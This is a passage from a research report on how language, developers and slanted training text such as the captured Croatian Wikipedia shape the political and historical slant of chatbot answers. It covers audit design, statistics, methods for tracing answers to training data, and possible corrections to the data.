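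The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey developers about their beliefs, and they acknowledge that they couldn't identify what caused the differences. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. The researchers suggest that Alibaba may have wanted its model to beat Western ones on international leaderboards, which would make the slant as much commercial as ideological.

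Each model also rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm accounts of an activist, yet one might rate its account as positive and the other as neutral. If the same outside judge rated every description, the results would show how much of the difference lies in the descriptions themselves.

### A Chinese model that did worse in English

DeepSeek Chat defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan more often in English than in Chinese when Ko (2026) tested it for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. It passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and only one in English. A model that simply repeated the balance of views in each language's text should do the opposite, because mainland China produces far more Chinese text than Taiwan does and its censors remove support for Taiwanese independence.

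Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, wrote the questions and scored the answers, with a second reviewer for the doubtful ones. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and avoid a list of phrases such as "One China principle". An answer that used that phrase only to explain Beijing's position could therefore fail.

Ko found a statistically significant language gap in only one of the 17 models, DeepSeek Chat (p = 0.046), and even that result is doubtful. The model's results differed between the languages on four questions, which is too few for the test Ko used to be reliable. All four differences favoured Chinese, but if each were equally likely to favour either language, all four would point the same way one time in eight. Ko also reports that 15 models were inconsistent between languages, but the paper's own results are identical in both languages for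 five of the 17.

Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers to promote Beijing's position abroad, but calls this speculative. Ordinary post-training could have the same result without that aim, if it taught the model a standard answer about Taiwan that it produces more reliably in English. Either explanation would mean the amount of Chinese and English training text isn't enough to predict the slant of the model's answers.

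Another possible explanation is the script. Ko's Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not on the mainland, so the answers may have drawn on Taiwanese writing. In that case the training text would still matter, but researchers would have to count traditional and simplified Chinese separately.

In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names, places or dates. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini these questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o then flagged answers that contained Chinese state propaganda or hostility to the United States.

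| Answers flagged | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Propaganda, o3-mini | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Anti-American, DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Anti-American, o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The script affected the rate of propaganda more than the developer did. Switching o3-mini from traditional to simplified characters raised the share of answers flagged as propaganda by 3.2 percentage points, while switching from o3-mini to DeepSeek-R1 in simplified Chinese raised it by 2.0. The two scripts record much the same language, but text in each mostly comes from different places, so this is fairly good evidence that the training text influences the answers. Hostility to the United States appeared only in DeepSeek-R1's answers. GPT-4o flagged an answer as propaganda if it found even a slight trace of any of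 five features.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever produced propaganda in English in this test, yet it failed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages. The tests differ in many ways, but post-training may control what the model says about named, sensitive subjects such as Taiwan, while the training text has more influence on its answers to general questions. If so, an audit made up only of famous disputes would exaggerate the developer's role.

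Refusals are a clearer sign of the developer's influence, because models rarely learn to decline questions from ordinary web text. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused six geopolitical questions that ChatGPT answered. In Ko's test, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error message for several questions about Taiwan, which suggests a filter blocked them before the model could answer.

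### Fewer refusals, more official framing

A model can also answer fluently while giving the government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that accept images and text, seven of them Chinese, with 200 photographs on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Xinjiang. An LLM judge checked whether the answers advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

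Across 21,708 trials, the judge found this framing in 16.0% of answers in Chinese and 5.9% in English. The rate rose in every model.

| Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Two non-Chinese models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

As in the audit by Guey and colleagues, language had an effect regardless of who built the model. The effect of the developer's country is less certain. Chinese models used official framing 3.2 times as often as the others according to one judge, but only 1.6 times as often according to another. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and with only two non-Chinese models, any estimate of it would be imprecise. In a sample, the main judge missed more than half of the cases that a majority of human experts had identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

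The gap between Chinese and other models was about 12 points on politically sensitive images and 3 points on harmless ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the government influences how companies align their models, rather than a general difference in training data or ability. But Waight and colleagues found that, among Chinese web pages, official wording is most common in those about political leaders and institutions. A model that learned its framing from such pages could show the same pattern without any political post-training.

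The models used official framing in 36.5% of answers when the researchers named a subject in text without showing a picture, and in 9.8% when the researchers showed a picture of the same subject. The framing probably comes mainly from what the models associate with the name, and much less from the image.

The researchers also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Refusals | Official framing | Typical answer length in characters |
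|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may not notice that a fluent answer describes a parade instead of a massacre. Longer answers have more room for an official phrase, which may explain part of the increase in official framing. But length can't explain the last step, when official framing rose by more than half even though answers became slightly shorter.

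The generations also differ in size and design, and the study can't show whether Alibaba changed the training text, the post-training or both. Testing each generation before and after post-training, as Ceron and colleagues did with the political stances of open models, would help separate the effects of training text and post-training.

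## How can an inherited slant be measured and traced to its source?

Researchers can measure a slant in a model's answers with a few hundred well-matched questions. Tracing it to the people who wrote the training text is much harder, and apparently no published study links a model's answers to one skewed Wikipedia edition. But the tools for such a study exist, and the Croatian edition would suit it well because editors have since repaired it.

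### How to run an audit

Auditors should choose the disputes to include before they see any answers, or they may end up with those where the model looks worst. For their inventions audit, Guey and colleagues accepted a dispute only if someone could ask "who invented it", the main claimants came from at least two countries, and a peer-reviewed source documented the rival claims. They fixed this rule in advance but didn't register it publicly. Waight and colleagues did register the plan for their human-rated comparison of Chinese and English answers, so anyone can check whether they followed it.

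The questions must match in every language, including their assumptions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of political questions that differed in a contested term or a built-in premise. Answers moved towards the side the wording favoured, and some models changed sides. In the open models, the average shift was 0.88 points for terms and 1.22 for premises. An auditor who asked about the "liberation" of Bessarabia in Russian and its "occupation" in Romanian would therefore be measuring the slant of the questions.

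Translation can introduce the same problem by accident. Guey and colleagues prepared 1,380 questions in twelve languages, checked the grammar of each one, and put the names into the right script. But a grammatical question can still have the wrong meaning, like the Russian question about the war in Ukraine that asked roughly which side "came forward". One safeguard is to have a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate each question back.

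An audit also needs a control language, whose speakers have little stake in the dispute, and control topics, on which the languages have no reason to differ. The audit of disputes between the United States and China used Portuguese as its control language, and the inventions audit used magnetic resonance imaging as its control topic. Any gap on the control topics gives a rough idea of how large a gap can arise without a national dispute.

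A model's answers to the same question can vary, so auditors should ask each question several times. They should also turn off web search, record the exact version of the model, and check that its answers are complete. One model in the inventions audit, GLM-5.1, finished only about 23% of its answers until the researchers switched off its internal reasoning. If they had kept the cut-off answers, they would have counted claimants as missing when the model had not reached them yet.

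The people or models rating the answers shouldn't know which language each one came from. Waight and colleagues made two versions of every pair, one entirely in Chinese and one entirely in English. A rater might recognize translated prose, but each answer is translated in one version and original in the other, so using both versions keeps this clue from consistently favouring one language.

Guey and colleagues write in their main text that the LLM judges saw only the answers, but in their supplement that the judges also received the question and its language. This discrepancy probably matters little for counting names, but it could matter a lot for rating favourability, because a judge may associate questions in Russian with pro-Russian answers, which could skew its ratings.

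### Checking the judges

In the inventions audit, two LLM judges agreed almost perfectly about who was mentioned, but on only 79.1% of answers when classifying how openly an answer acknowledged the dispute. Even when judges agree, both can be wrong. Johnson and colleagues urge caution about using language models to assess neutrality, partly because most commercial models have trained on Wikipedia. A judge that has learned one Wikipedia edition's account of a war might rate that account as neutral.

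Human ratings of a random sample can correct for some of this:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

For example, suppose a judge rates the Chinese answer as more favourable in 70% of all pairs. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the judge chooses the Chinese answer 66% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time. Subtracting this six-point difference from 70% gives a corrected rate of 64%. Waight and colleagues used a more elaborate method of this kind, with the majority view of three research assistants as the standard.

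The correction is only as good as the raters, who can have national loyalties too. An audit of Romanian and Hungarian history should therefore use raters from both countries and report how often they disagree.

### Three ways to express a difference

Let p₁ be the share of answers in one language that mention a person or fact, and p₀ the share in another. The simplest measure is the difference in mention rates, p₁ − p₀. The second is the odds ratio,

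[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

which is 1 when the languages don't differ.

An audit should report both the percentage-point difference and the odds ratio, because they can rank the same results differently. Asking in Russian raised Popov's mention rate from 48% to 85%, a difference of 37 points and an odds ratio of about 6. Asking in Chinese raised Bi Sheng's from 79% to 98%, a difference of only 19 points but an odds ratio of about 13. Popov's gain affects more users, since 37 more people in every hundred will read his name. The odds ratio gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move.

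Mention rates don't capture tone, so researchers who want to compare whole answers often use a pairwise win rate. Raters see two answers and choose the one more favourable to, say, the Romanian side. Over n pairs, the win rate for one language is

(wins + ½ × ties) / n.

A win rate of 50% means that the model is no more favourable in one language than the other on average, while a model that is always slightly more favourable in Romanian would score 100%.

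### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor asks a model about a massacre 100 times in English and 100 times in the local language. The model mentions that a local militia took part in 70 of the English answers and 55 of the local ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.133, or about 13 points.

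The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. The odds ratio is (70/30) / (55/45) = 1.9, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 3.4. If raters compared the answers in 100 pairs and found the local one more favourable to the militia in 62, the win rate would be 62%, give or take about 10 points.

Now suppose the auditor had used 20 different questions and asked each one five times. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so 100 answers contain less information than 100 independent ones. If m is the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of

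1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the margin of error grows from 13 to 23 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. Comparing the languages question by question would usually narrow the margin again, because some questions prompt answers that mention the militia in any language.

Guey and colleagues give Popov's gain a range of 34 to 39 points, which treats 825 Russian answers as independent even though they came from 15 questions, each put five times to 11 models. The range for their overall odds ratio is much wider, partly because it allows for the similarity of answers about the same dispute. Auditors usually learn more by adding disputes than by repeating the same questions.

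### Slanted compared with what?

A gap between a model's answers in two languages doesn't show which answer is slanted, or whether both are. To determine that, an auditor needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the same example of an invented massacre, the model mentions the militia in 55% of its local-language answers.

| Baseline | Invented figure for the baseline | Verdict on the local answers |
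|---|---|---|
| The English answers | 70% mention the militia | Mention it too rarely |
| The average of ten other languages | 45% mention it | Mention it too often |
| Historians' consensus | The militia took part | Leave out an established fact 45% of the time |
| Views weighted by reliable sources | 55% of scholarly accounts discuss it | About right |

English is the most convenient baseline. Waight and colleagues defend using it to detect an effect of language because models seem to use English internally. But the English answer isn't necessarily neutral, as the Romanian-leaning citations in the English article on Posada illustrate.

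Averaging across other languages gives less weight to any one national account, but it assumes that accounts in different languages are independent. If the accounts of a massacre in eight of ten languages come from translated English reports, the average mostly reflects the English version.

Historians' consensus is the best standard for settled facts, such as whether a camp existed. It works less well where historians are divided along national lines. Weighting views by reliable sources, as Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires, can handle such disputes, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable and read them. Ratings from outside organizations help only partly. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 29 million citations in English Wikipedia, of which only 16.6% could be matched to a rating of political slant and 10.4% to a rating of reliability.

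Their 2025 guidance states plainly that there is no "neutral" corpus to compare Wikipedia with. They suggest choosing the comparison to suit the subject:

- news reports for recent events
- textbooks or encyclopedias written by experts for particular historical topics
- other language editions for subjects specific to one culture

They warn that comparing Wikipedia with a rival that deliberately follows different policies, such as Ruwiki or the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, may only confirm an expected difference. They also recommend using several measures and reporting all of them.

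The guidance concerns articles, but most of it applies to chatbots. For example, Johnson and colleagues point out that every article on a conflict can be balanced while the edition as a whole covers only one side's atrocities. Similarly, auditors who ask a model only about one side's crimes can't detect that it leaves out the other side's.

A model can also give the same answer in every language and still be wrong. If it has learned only one account of a battle, it will repeat that account in every language and show no gap. GPT-3.5 overstated the death tolls of airstrikes in both Hebrew and Arabic, so closing the gap between those languages would not have made its answers correct. Auditors should therefore report accuracy separately from the language gap, at least for questions with a factual answer.

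### Finding the words in the training text

If a model's training text is public, the most direct way to trace an answer is to search that text for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a tool that does this within seconds for the Olmo models, across trillions of tokens. It looks for what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls maximal matching spans. Each is a stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, doesn't split a word or cross a sentence boundary, and isn't part of a longer match.

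The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much like the entries in a dictionary. To look up a passage, the software finds where the passage would fall in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so the software can skip the rest. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, which repeats this search from every token in an answer. The paper also identifies a flaw in OLMoTrace, which merges overlapping matches and can therefore highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus.

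Suppose a model called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp". A search of its training data could list the pages containing that phrase, which might include the old Croatian Wikipedia article, copies of it, and newspaper articles criticizing it. The matches would show that the phrase was available to the model, but not which page the model learned it from. If the model expressed the same idea in different words, the search might find nothing.

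How researchers search a corpus also affects what they find. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX for government or court web addresses and for official wording. The two searches found about the same number of documents, but mostly different ones. Likewise, a search for Wikipedia's web address would miss copies of its articles on other sites.

For commercial models, researchers have to fall back on memorization tests, like the one with official Chinese phrases. Such a test needs a comparison group. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured memorization in models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models further on groups of English Wikipedia pages, repeated some groups more than others, and left one group out to see what the models had already memorized.

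A similar test could compare how often the model completes sentences that appeared in the Croatian edition only during the nationalist takeover with how often it completes sentences that editors wrote after it was trained. If the model completed many more of the older sentences, it probably trained on an old copy of the edition.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Other methods estimate a document's influence on a model even when the model doesn't repeat its words. Training on a document pushes the model's weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. A question and its answer also have a gradient. If the two point the same way, training on the document should make that answer more likely. In simplified form, the score is

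(g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| × |g_q|),

where g_d is the gradient for the document and g_q the gradient for the question. TrackStar is one method based on this idea. Another, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run to estimate how well the model would have predicted an answer if a given document had been missing.

The study closest to the missing one on a skewed edition is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), which uses both methods. It examined 125 edits to English Wikipedia by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small volunteer group that includes Gnauck. The group adds sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, politicians and related subjects.

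For the TrackStar test, the researchers paired 36 sections from the group's edits with 36 other sections from the same articles. They tested which sections most influenced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about animal welfare. The group's sections made up 68% of the top five, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On other questions about the same organizations, such as how many stores a supermarket has, their share was 52%.

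For the MAGIC test, they trained a smaller Llama model on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They repeated this with the documents in five different orders. In every run, all ten of the most influential documents for questions about animal welfare came from the group, compared with four to six of the top ten for general questions.

They also trained one copy of the smaller model on the group's passages alone and measured its perplexity on text about animal welfare. Perplexity is

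exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens. A lower value means the model predicts the text better. The training reduced it from 11.9 to 8.4.

The evidence from Brazilek and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a small editing campaign can shape how models handle a subject, because none of the comparison passages were about animal welfare. Almost any text about caged hens will help a model predict other text about caged hens, whoever wrote it. To isolate the group's influence, the researchers would need comparison passages on the same subject by other writers, a test they propose themselves. They also measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. The group's edits made up half of the documents in the MAGIC test but would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus.

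The edits that repeatedly ranked near the top contained specific commitments, dates and named organizations, rather than brief statements of a politician's position. If the same pattern holds for contested history, an editor who inserts a precise but false death toll might influence a model more than one who writes in a patriotic tone.

### Changing the text and training again

The most convincing way to trace a slant to its source is to change the suspected text, train again and compare the results. Waight and colleagues did this by adding scripted news at the end of a model's training, where it probably has more effect than it would in an ordinary mixture. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a method that avoids much of this problem:

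1. Choose the questions on which the model shows the behaviour.
2. Find the documents that seem relevant in one stretch of its original training text.
3. Change those documents, return to the version of the model saved just before that stretch, and repeat the training.

The new version is trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the changed documents. To study factual knowledge, the researchers altered documents in which two linked names appeared together, and to study gender bias, they swapped pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. Their results supported earlier findings that such combinations of words affect what models learn. But the documents they identified did not fully explain the models' knowledge or biases, so other text must also have contributed.

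Rewriting every page that mentions both the Ustasha and Jasenovac might therefore leave part of a slant in place. The method also covers only one stretch of training, and it requires the model's saved versions and the exact order of its data, which few developers have released.

In an earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings trained separately on two whole encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and allows only government outlets as sources on sensitive subjects. Yang and Roberts measured whether words such as "democracy" were closer to "stability" or to "chaos". The embeddings differed significantly on democracy, Chinese historical events and political figures.

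They then used each set of embeddings in a program that classified news headlines as positive or negative. Both versions were trained on the same headlines, but they gave significantly different ratings to headlines about elections, the Communist Party and historical events. So the choice of encyclopedia can change how a program treats the past. However, Baidu Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia and covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of censorship. These embeddings also represent single words and can't answer questions about what happened.

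### Which other explanations can each method exclude?

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that models take from society's writing from restrictions that governments require companies to build in, but the two often occur together. Buyl and colleagues give the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Russian text may make up a larger share of its training data than it would for a model that supports many languages, and the company also has to follow Russian law.

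| Method | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control topics and languages | A model that is simply more positive, or weaker, in one language | Special post-training on the disputed subject |
| Searching open training text | The developer's corpus didn't contain the wording | Whether the wording affected the answer |
| Memorization test | Lucky guesses, if the comparison group is good | Whether the memorized text changed the model's position |
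| Estimates of influence | Unrelated documents mattered as much | Other writing on the same subject |
| Retraining with changed text | Differences in post-training, questions or the rest of the corpus | How large the effect is in a commercial model |

Researchers can also test a model before post-training. If the slant is already present, post-training didn't create it. At that stage the model only predicts text and may not answer questions reliably, but researchers can give it the start of a sentence about Jasenovac and compare the probabilities of two endings, such as "extermination camp" and "labour camp".

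### The missing test on Wikipedia

The Croatian edition allows an unusually clean experiment because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. Researchers could train several copies of one model, some on the edition from before the repair and some on the edition from after it, then ask them all the same questions. The encyclopedia also grew and changed in other ways after 2020, so comparing whole editions wouldn't isolate the effect of the repair. A better design would use four sets of text.

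| Copy of the model | Croatian text added in training |
|---|---|
| Old | The whole edition from October 2020 |
| New | The whole edition today |
| Mixed | Today's edition, with the 2020 versions of articles on the Ustasha and the Yugoslav wars |
| None | The same amount of Croatian text from other sources |

The clearest comparison is between the mixed and new copies, because their training text differs only in the contested articles. The researchers should choose those articles by a fixed rule, such as category membership, rather than picking the worst ones.

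They should also blend the encyclopedia with ordinary Croatian web text at several levels, perhaps 1%, 5% and 20%, to cover the range that developers' choices can produce. Training several copies on each mixture, with the documents in different orders, would show how much answers vary by chance. All the copies should then receive the same post-training.

The questions should cover Jasenovac, the war crimes convictions of the 1990s and Istrian identity, where the old articles were misleading. Srebrenica would be a useful control, because Croatian Wikipedia described it as a genocide, as the courts did. Football and geography could also serve as controls. Historians who read Croatian could rate the untranslated answers without knowing which copy produced them.

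Let M and N be the shares of answers that the historians rate as misleading for the mixed and new copies, on contested questions (c) and control questions (u). The effect of the old articles is then

(M_c − N_c) − (M_u − N_u).

Subtracting the second difference removes any general decline in quality. The researchers could repeat the questions in Bosnian, English and both Serbian alphabets to see how far the effect spreads.

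Almost any existing model has probably already trained on Croatian Wikipedia, perhaps including pages from the takeover, so the old text might add little new. Researchers could avoid this by starting with a model whose developers left Croatian out of the training data, or by training a small one from scratch, though a small model might write Croatian too badly for anyone to judge its account of history.

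The experiment should be affordable. Waight and colleagues used a model that fits on a single graphics processor and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The Croatian edition probably has at least twice as much text as they used for each copy of the model, and the design needs dozens of copies, but the total computation is still tiny compared with training a commercial model.

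A clear effect at every level would be the first direct evidence that taking over an encyclopedia can change what a model says about history. An effect at 20% but not at 1% would mean that the influence depends on how often developers repeat Wikipedia in training. If there is no effect even at 20%, the next test should use more obscure events, which fewer other sources cover.

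## Can the slant be corrected in the text before training?

Volunteers have repaired much of the Croatian Wikipedia, but they regained control of it only in 2020, seven years after its bias became a public scandal. Developers can act sooner by changing the mix of documents they train on. Both approaches are hardest in a language with little text, because a model may learn most of the language from the slanted source.

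### What the Wikimedia Foundation can do

The Wikimedia Foundation can ban people from all its projects and remove administrators' powers, but it doesn't write or edit articles. Under its policy, a global ban is a last resort. It usually follows a complaint and an investigation, and several staff members must approve it.

Even Jimmy Wales, who helped found Wikipedia, has no special authority over its content. In November 2025 Wales objected to the English article "Gaza genocide" and proposed saying that governments and legal bodies disagreed about the term. One editor replied that Wales was "just an editor", as Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*

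Banning six editors from the Serbian edition in March 2026 did not remove what they had written. Their text stays in the articles until someone rewrites it, and Bluerasberry and colleagues note that the record of the edits remains public. A developer who copied the edition a week after the bans would have collected almost the same text as a week before.

Bans can also make a community narrower. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia and removed the powers of twelve administrators from mainland China, according to Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021). Mainland and Hong Kong editors had been fighting over articles on the 2019 protests. If the banned users had threatened others, as news reports suggested, the Foundation had good reason to act. But older figures suggest that most of the edition's writers already lived outside the mainland,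 so the bans can't have made the group more varied.

A code of conduct has covered all Wikimedia projects since December 2020. Local volunteers enforce it first, and a separate volunteer committee reviews cases they can't settle, according to the Ghanaian news site Citi Newsroom. The committee matters most in a captured edition, where a complaint might go first to the administrators it concerns. The expert who assessed the Croatian edition wrote that public debate among Wikimedia editors had failed to fix it and that no adequate alternative existed (quoted in The Signpost, 2021). The committee partly fills that gap, although its code governs editors' behaviour and doesn't cover the accuracy of the history they write.

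An edition can also limit its administrators before anything goes wrong by giving them fixed terms, requiring a second administrator to confirm any long block, or letting blocked editors appeal to someone outside the edition. These limits take volunteers' time, which small editions lack. If an edition has only two administrators, requiring both to agree gives each a veto over the other, so an outside appeal would probably suit it better.

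### A common rule on neutrality

In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation set up a working group to standardize neutrality policies across all 342 language editions, according to the University of Technology Sydney article *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (UTS, 2025). The article presents this as a change for the Foundation, which had mostly stayed out of editorial decisions. The group consisted of experienced editors and Foundation trustees. Its first product, announced in a message from the Wikimedia Foundation (2025), was a comparison of the existing policies.

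*A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents the group's proposal, a standard only a few sentences long that neither local policies nor a consensus of editors can override. An edition can adopt it by referring to it. Many small editions had no neutrality policy, or only a link to the long, complicated English one, and their leading editors told the group they had neither the time nor the experience to write their own. Editors from all projects could comment on the proposal between 17 June and 15 July 2026.

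Under the proposed text, articles should reflect "the range of knowledge" in reliable sources, but the text omits the English policy's requirement to present views in proportion to their prominence. The Croatian article on the Jasenovac camp broke that requirement by giving Holocaust deniers' figures the same weight as historians'. Without the requirement, a critic would have had to show that the deniers were unreliable sources, and the administrators who favoured the deniers would have decided whether they were.

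One editor objected in the comments that a global rule changes little if each edition still applies it by consensus, which often amounts to a vote. *Templates and sovereignty* gives this some support. It traces 15 Wikipedia rules over 15 years, mainly in the English and Spanish editions, and finds that a very small number of editors determined which rules had authority. A common standard would therefore help editors challenge a slanted article, but it probably wouldn't restrain a group that already controls enforcement.

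Decisions about particular sources have a clearer effect. Johnson and colleagues cite research which found that after editors judged a source unreliable, the median time it stayed in articles fell to a third. But a small edition may not have enough people to make such judgements, and a captured edition could use them to exclude good historians.

### Do new editors change the articles?

Recruiting people from missing groups might do more than a new rule, but the evidence is indirect. The 2017 study that estimated the politics of English Wikipedia's editors also found that politically mixed groups wrote higher-quality articles than one-sided groups, most clearly on political subjects. Part of this link may exist because prominent, well-kept articles attract editors of every kind. A high-quality article can also be unfair.

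Johnson and colleagues cite another study, in which English Wikipedia's slant on American politics shrank steadily over its first ten years, particularly as editors created new articles. If newcomers mostly add articles, an edition can become more balanced overall while its old article on a massacre hardly changes. Efforts to close Wikipedia's gender gap also often add articles, and one produced a biography of the Serbian feminist and critic Paulina Lebl-Albala. A model can learn about her from that biography, but it will learn nothing new from it about the Yugoslav wars.

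Neither study measured how much an account of a war changes when a missing group joins. Researchers could test this by choosing pairs of similar articles, inviting historians from the missing group to work on one randomly chosen article in each pair, and comparing the two a year later.

Other campaigns recruit people to add sources, such as #1Lib1Ref, which asks librarians and others each January to add one reference to Wikipedia. The Serbian edition came first in 2026, according to Planet Wikimedia's *Serbian Wikipedia takes first place again in the global #1Lib1Ref 2026 campaign* (2026). More references make an article easier to check, but the Romanian article on the Battle of Posada already had dozens, nearly all supporting the Romanian side. Asking for a reference in a neighbour's language might help more. Editors would need access to those sources, and the Wikipedia Library, which gives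 editors free access to publications, doesn't fully support every language.

Recruiting new editors can put them at risk. Editors in Russia could face prosecution if the authorities declare the Wikimedia Foundation "undesirable", according to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026). Saudi courts have given two Arabic Wikipedia volunteers long prison sentences. In such countries, new editors may have to come mainly from the diaspora, whose view of the country's history may be as untypical as that of the existing editors.

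### Using less of a dominant source

Developers can reduce a source's influence without changing a word of it. Let W be the number of words from Wikipedia, N the number from everything else, and s the share of the training text that the developer wants Wikipedia to have. The developer should keep a fraction

w = sN / ((1 − s)W)

of the Wikipedia text.

Suppose a small language has 60 million words of usable text, 36 million of them from Wikipedia. To reduce Wikipedia's share from 60% to 25%, the developer would keep only 8 million of the Wikipedia words, or 22%. The table uses the same invented figures to compare this with other choices.

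| Choice | Total words | Wikipedia | Other local text | Translated English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60 million | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Remove Wikipedia | 24 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Keep 22% of Wikipedia | 32 million | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Add 84 million words of local books | 144 million | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Add 84 million words translated from English | 144 million | 25% | 17% | 58% |

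Keeping only 22% of Wikipedia removes almost half of the model's training text in the language. The developer could repeat the remaining text to make up the quantity, but this would add no new facts or vocabulary. Removing Wikipedia entirely would discard even more text, and the training data would then be dominated by whoever wrote most of the other 24 million words, perhaps a state broadcaster.

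The loss could affect both the model's knowledge and its command of the language. After Oji and colleagues removed the Persian sentences about the relevant subjects, their model could use much less of what it had learned in English when working in Persian. The Guarani Mbya translator handled everyday sentences better with the Bible and a dictionary than with the dictionary alone.

Deleting only the contested articles would remove much less text. If they made up 1% of this Wikipedia, the developer would lose 360,000 words, too few to make much difference to the model's grammar. But the model might lose most of what it could learn about those events in that language and have to rely on English accounts. Keeping the articles and adding rival accounts avoids this problem, provided that somebody has written them.

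### Finding more books and newspapers

The 84 million words of local books in the table would be about 1,050 books of 80,000 words each. Many languages have that many books, but developers need machine-readable copies and permission to use them.

For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten researchers and practitioners working on Serbian language technology. When asked why no larger high-quality collection of Serbian text exists, one answered, "Copyright." Serbia has no equivalent of the European Union rule that lets developers use published text for AI training unless the rights holders opt out. Researchers in Wales and Iceland dealt with a similar problem by working with publishers and writers' associations to get permission to use texts for free.

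Another obstacle is that Serbian libraries stored many early scans as pictures, so software still has to convert them into text, in two alphabets. Some texts no longer exist. In 1941 German bombs destroyed the National Library of Serbia and more than 500,000 volumes.

Out-of-copyright books are the easiest to add, but they are also the oldest, so they contain nothing about the wars of the 1990s. Many of their authors wrote about earlier wars when historians were more openly nationalist. Newspapers are more recent but may not widen the range of views. Nearly all of the Serbian state media pages in FineWeb2 come from government-controlled outlets, so a developer who adds newspapers has to check who controls them.

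### What translated text brings with it

Machine translation is the fastest way to add text, but in the table's last row it leaves English writers with 58% of the total. Suppose the language has ten pages on a local massacre and translation from English adds a hundred more. The model would then learn mainly the English account, and users might mistake its answers for the local view. The English account could be more accurate than the local one, but it isn't automatically neutral.

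Bad translation can also damage the language a model produces. One of Antonijević Ubois's interviewees said that Serbia's state-funded Institute for Artificial Intelligence had trained a model on OpenAI content machine-translated into Serbian, and blamed this for the model's invented words, including one based on the English "affection". If a chatbot wrote that content, the Serbian model may also have picked up habits from OpenAI's post-training.

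For contested history, translating articles from neighbouring countries' languages would be more useful than translating large amounts of English text. A Romanian translation of the Hungarian article on Posada would introduce sources that the Romanian article almost entirely lacks. People could check a few hundred such translations by hand, but these would add little to the model's general knowledge of the language.

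Translation can also carry slant from a smaller edition into the English one. In March 2026 the English edition banned most AI-written article text, but still lets editors use language models to translate articles from other editions, under certain rules. An editor commenting on Bluerasberry and colleagues' report had found very poor English articles that were translations from Serbian. A one-sided account that enters English this way could reach models in many other languages.

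### Recording where documents come from

Developers can make these corrections only if they know who published each document, when they collected it, and whether it is a translation. They could then replace a 2019 copy of a Croatian article with the current version, or see that a hundred apparently local pages on a massacre were translated from English.

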